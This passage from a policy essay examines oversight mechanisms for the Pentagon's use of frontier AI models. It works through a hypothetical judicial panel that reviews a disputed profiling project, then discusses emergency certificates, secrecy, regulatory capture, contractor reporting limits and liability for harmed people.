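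- *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* describes a review body inside an AI company. Four members would come from its research division, two from its government sales side and one from outside. They could send their concerns about a contract to the board of directors but could not block it.
- *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a foundation, not specifically for military AI, that would publish judgments on AI organizations' answers about who controls them. It would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund took part.
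- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. A podcast from Lawfare compares it to FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, and asks whether allies would trust it.

A panel can be useful even if its only power is to publish. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, makes recommendations that Meta can reject, but it tracks and publishes how Meta responds, according to Just Security. A panel reviewing classified work, however, could publish very little, so it would have to report to Congress.

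### One disputed request

Suppose Congress passed Slotkin's ban on profiling US residents without an individual legal basis and set up a panel of three federal judges to hear disputes. Technical staff with security clearances, borrowed from the nuclear laboratories, would help the judges, and a lawyer with a clearance would argue against the Pentagon. The Pentagon would have to register each intended use of a frontier model before that use began. This requirement extends Plummer's idea that AI labs should document intended uses before the military adopts their products. No bill contains this design, and the numbers are invented.

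1. **Day 0.** An analyst starts profiling 4,000 residents from purchased and public records. The register calls the project "foreign network analysis". One of the vendor's cleared engineers sees thousands of American names in the requests, and the vendor files a sealed objection with the panel and the Pentagon.
2. **Day 2.** The Pentagon must answer. The panel's staff read the logs themselves. The work then pauses, because the project concerns people at home and nobody has claimed an emergency.
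3. **Day 10.** The panel must rule. It asks for the legal basis for each person, and the Pentagon can give one for 60 of them. The judges let the analyst keep those 60 profiles and order the Pentagon to delete the rest.
4. **Day 17.** The panel sends the committees its ruling, the Pentagon's answer and the vendor's objection, all unedited.

The power to order deletion matters a great deal because a model that writes one profile a minute would have finished 2,880 of the 4,000 profiles before the pause. The ruling would also bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

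If the Pentagon believed that some of these people were about to attack a base, it could certify an emergency and continue, and the judges would rule afterwards. The surveillance court already works this way. The attorney general can approve emergency surveillance at once but must apply to the court within seven days.

A weapon in combat should probably stay in use unless the panel stops it. The panel could not review individual strikes when forces hit a thousand targets a day, but it could rule on a type of weapon or a way of using it, ideally before a war.

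### Where the procedure could break

In wartime the Pentagon could call everything an emergency, as it cited urgency when it excluded Anthropic without a hearing. The panel could set aside a certificate that looked false, but judges rarely do that during a war, and a ruling made after a strike could affect only later strikes. Requiring the Pentagon to renew the certificate every week and send Congress a copy would at least create a written record of its claims.

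Secrecy could keep the procedure from starting. The engineer in the example noticed because the vendor's staff worked alongside the users. With Claude Gov there would have been no one to notice, and an open-weight model may have no vendor to object. So soldiers and analysts would need the same right to file, and the panel's staff would have to inspect a sample of registered projects without waiting for a complaint, though a project missing from the register could still go unchecked.

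The record could also fail to reach Congress. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their government work and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Contractors who disobey could lose their contracts and future work, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the government's review and gives contractors no express protection if Congress holds them in contempt. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, writes that contractors must choose between risking the survival of their business now and facing contempt proceedings later.

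The White House says it is protecting presidential privileges from congressional overreach, and presidents of both parties have resisted such inquiries. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* (2026) predicts lawsuits over the order. A statute could avoid part of the problem by having the panel send the record instead of the vendor, though the president might still claim privilege over the Pentagon's answer.

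The government or the vendors could also capture the panel. Its staff would depend on the government for their clearances and would hear about threats mostly from the Pentagon, so they might adopt its views. The vendors could gain influence because few people understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies or hope to. An incumbent might file objections to slow a rival's project. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers involved throughout the regulation of AI weapons, and university researchers with no stake in a vendor would help limit the companies' influence. Rutter would rotate the industry members for the same reason.

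### What this leaves the company and the government

Under such a procedure, the company would give up the final say, but it would still state what its model can't safely do and hand over the test data behind that judgment. Gillibrand's bill already includes a duty to report dangerous behavior promptly. The company could also start a dispute and, if it lost, withdraw after a transition period long enough for the Pentagon to replace the model.

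A company will use these rights only if it doesn't expect to be punished for it. The House Armed Services Committee lists an amendment to the House defense bill, proposed by Representative George Whitesides, that would entitle US suppliers with a facility clearance to notice of a supply-chain-risk finding and a chance to respond. That would have helped Anthropic, but a secretary could still go ahead after hearing the response.

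The government would keep the decision, within the law, and should answer for the result. Existing law only partly supports this arrangement. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from some lawsuits over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. The last condition gives suppliers a good reason to disclose dangers. But companies don't build frontier models to military specifications, so an AI company might not be protected even if it had given a clear warning.

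The people harmed have even less to rely on. Federal law generally bars negligence claims against the US government for injuries abroad or from combat, so the families in Minab probably could not win damages from the Pentagon in an American court. An American might not be able to sue either, even if the panel found that they had been illegally profiled, because the ruling would be secret and the bills with the most specific surveillance bans don't include a right to sue. Congress could let the panel notify these people once the ruling no longer had to be secret, and let them claim a fixed sum.
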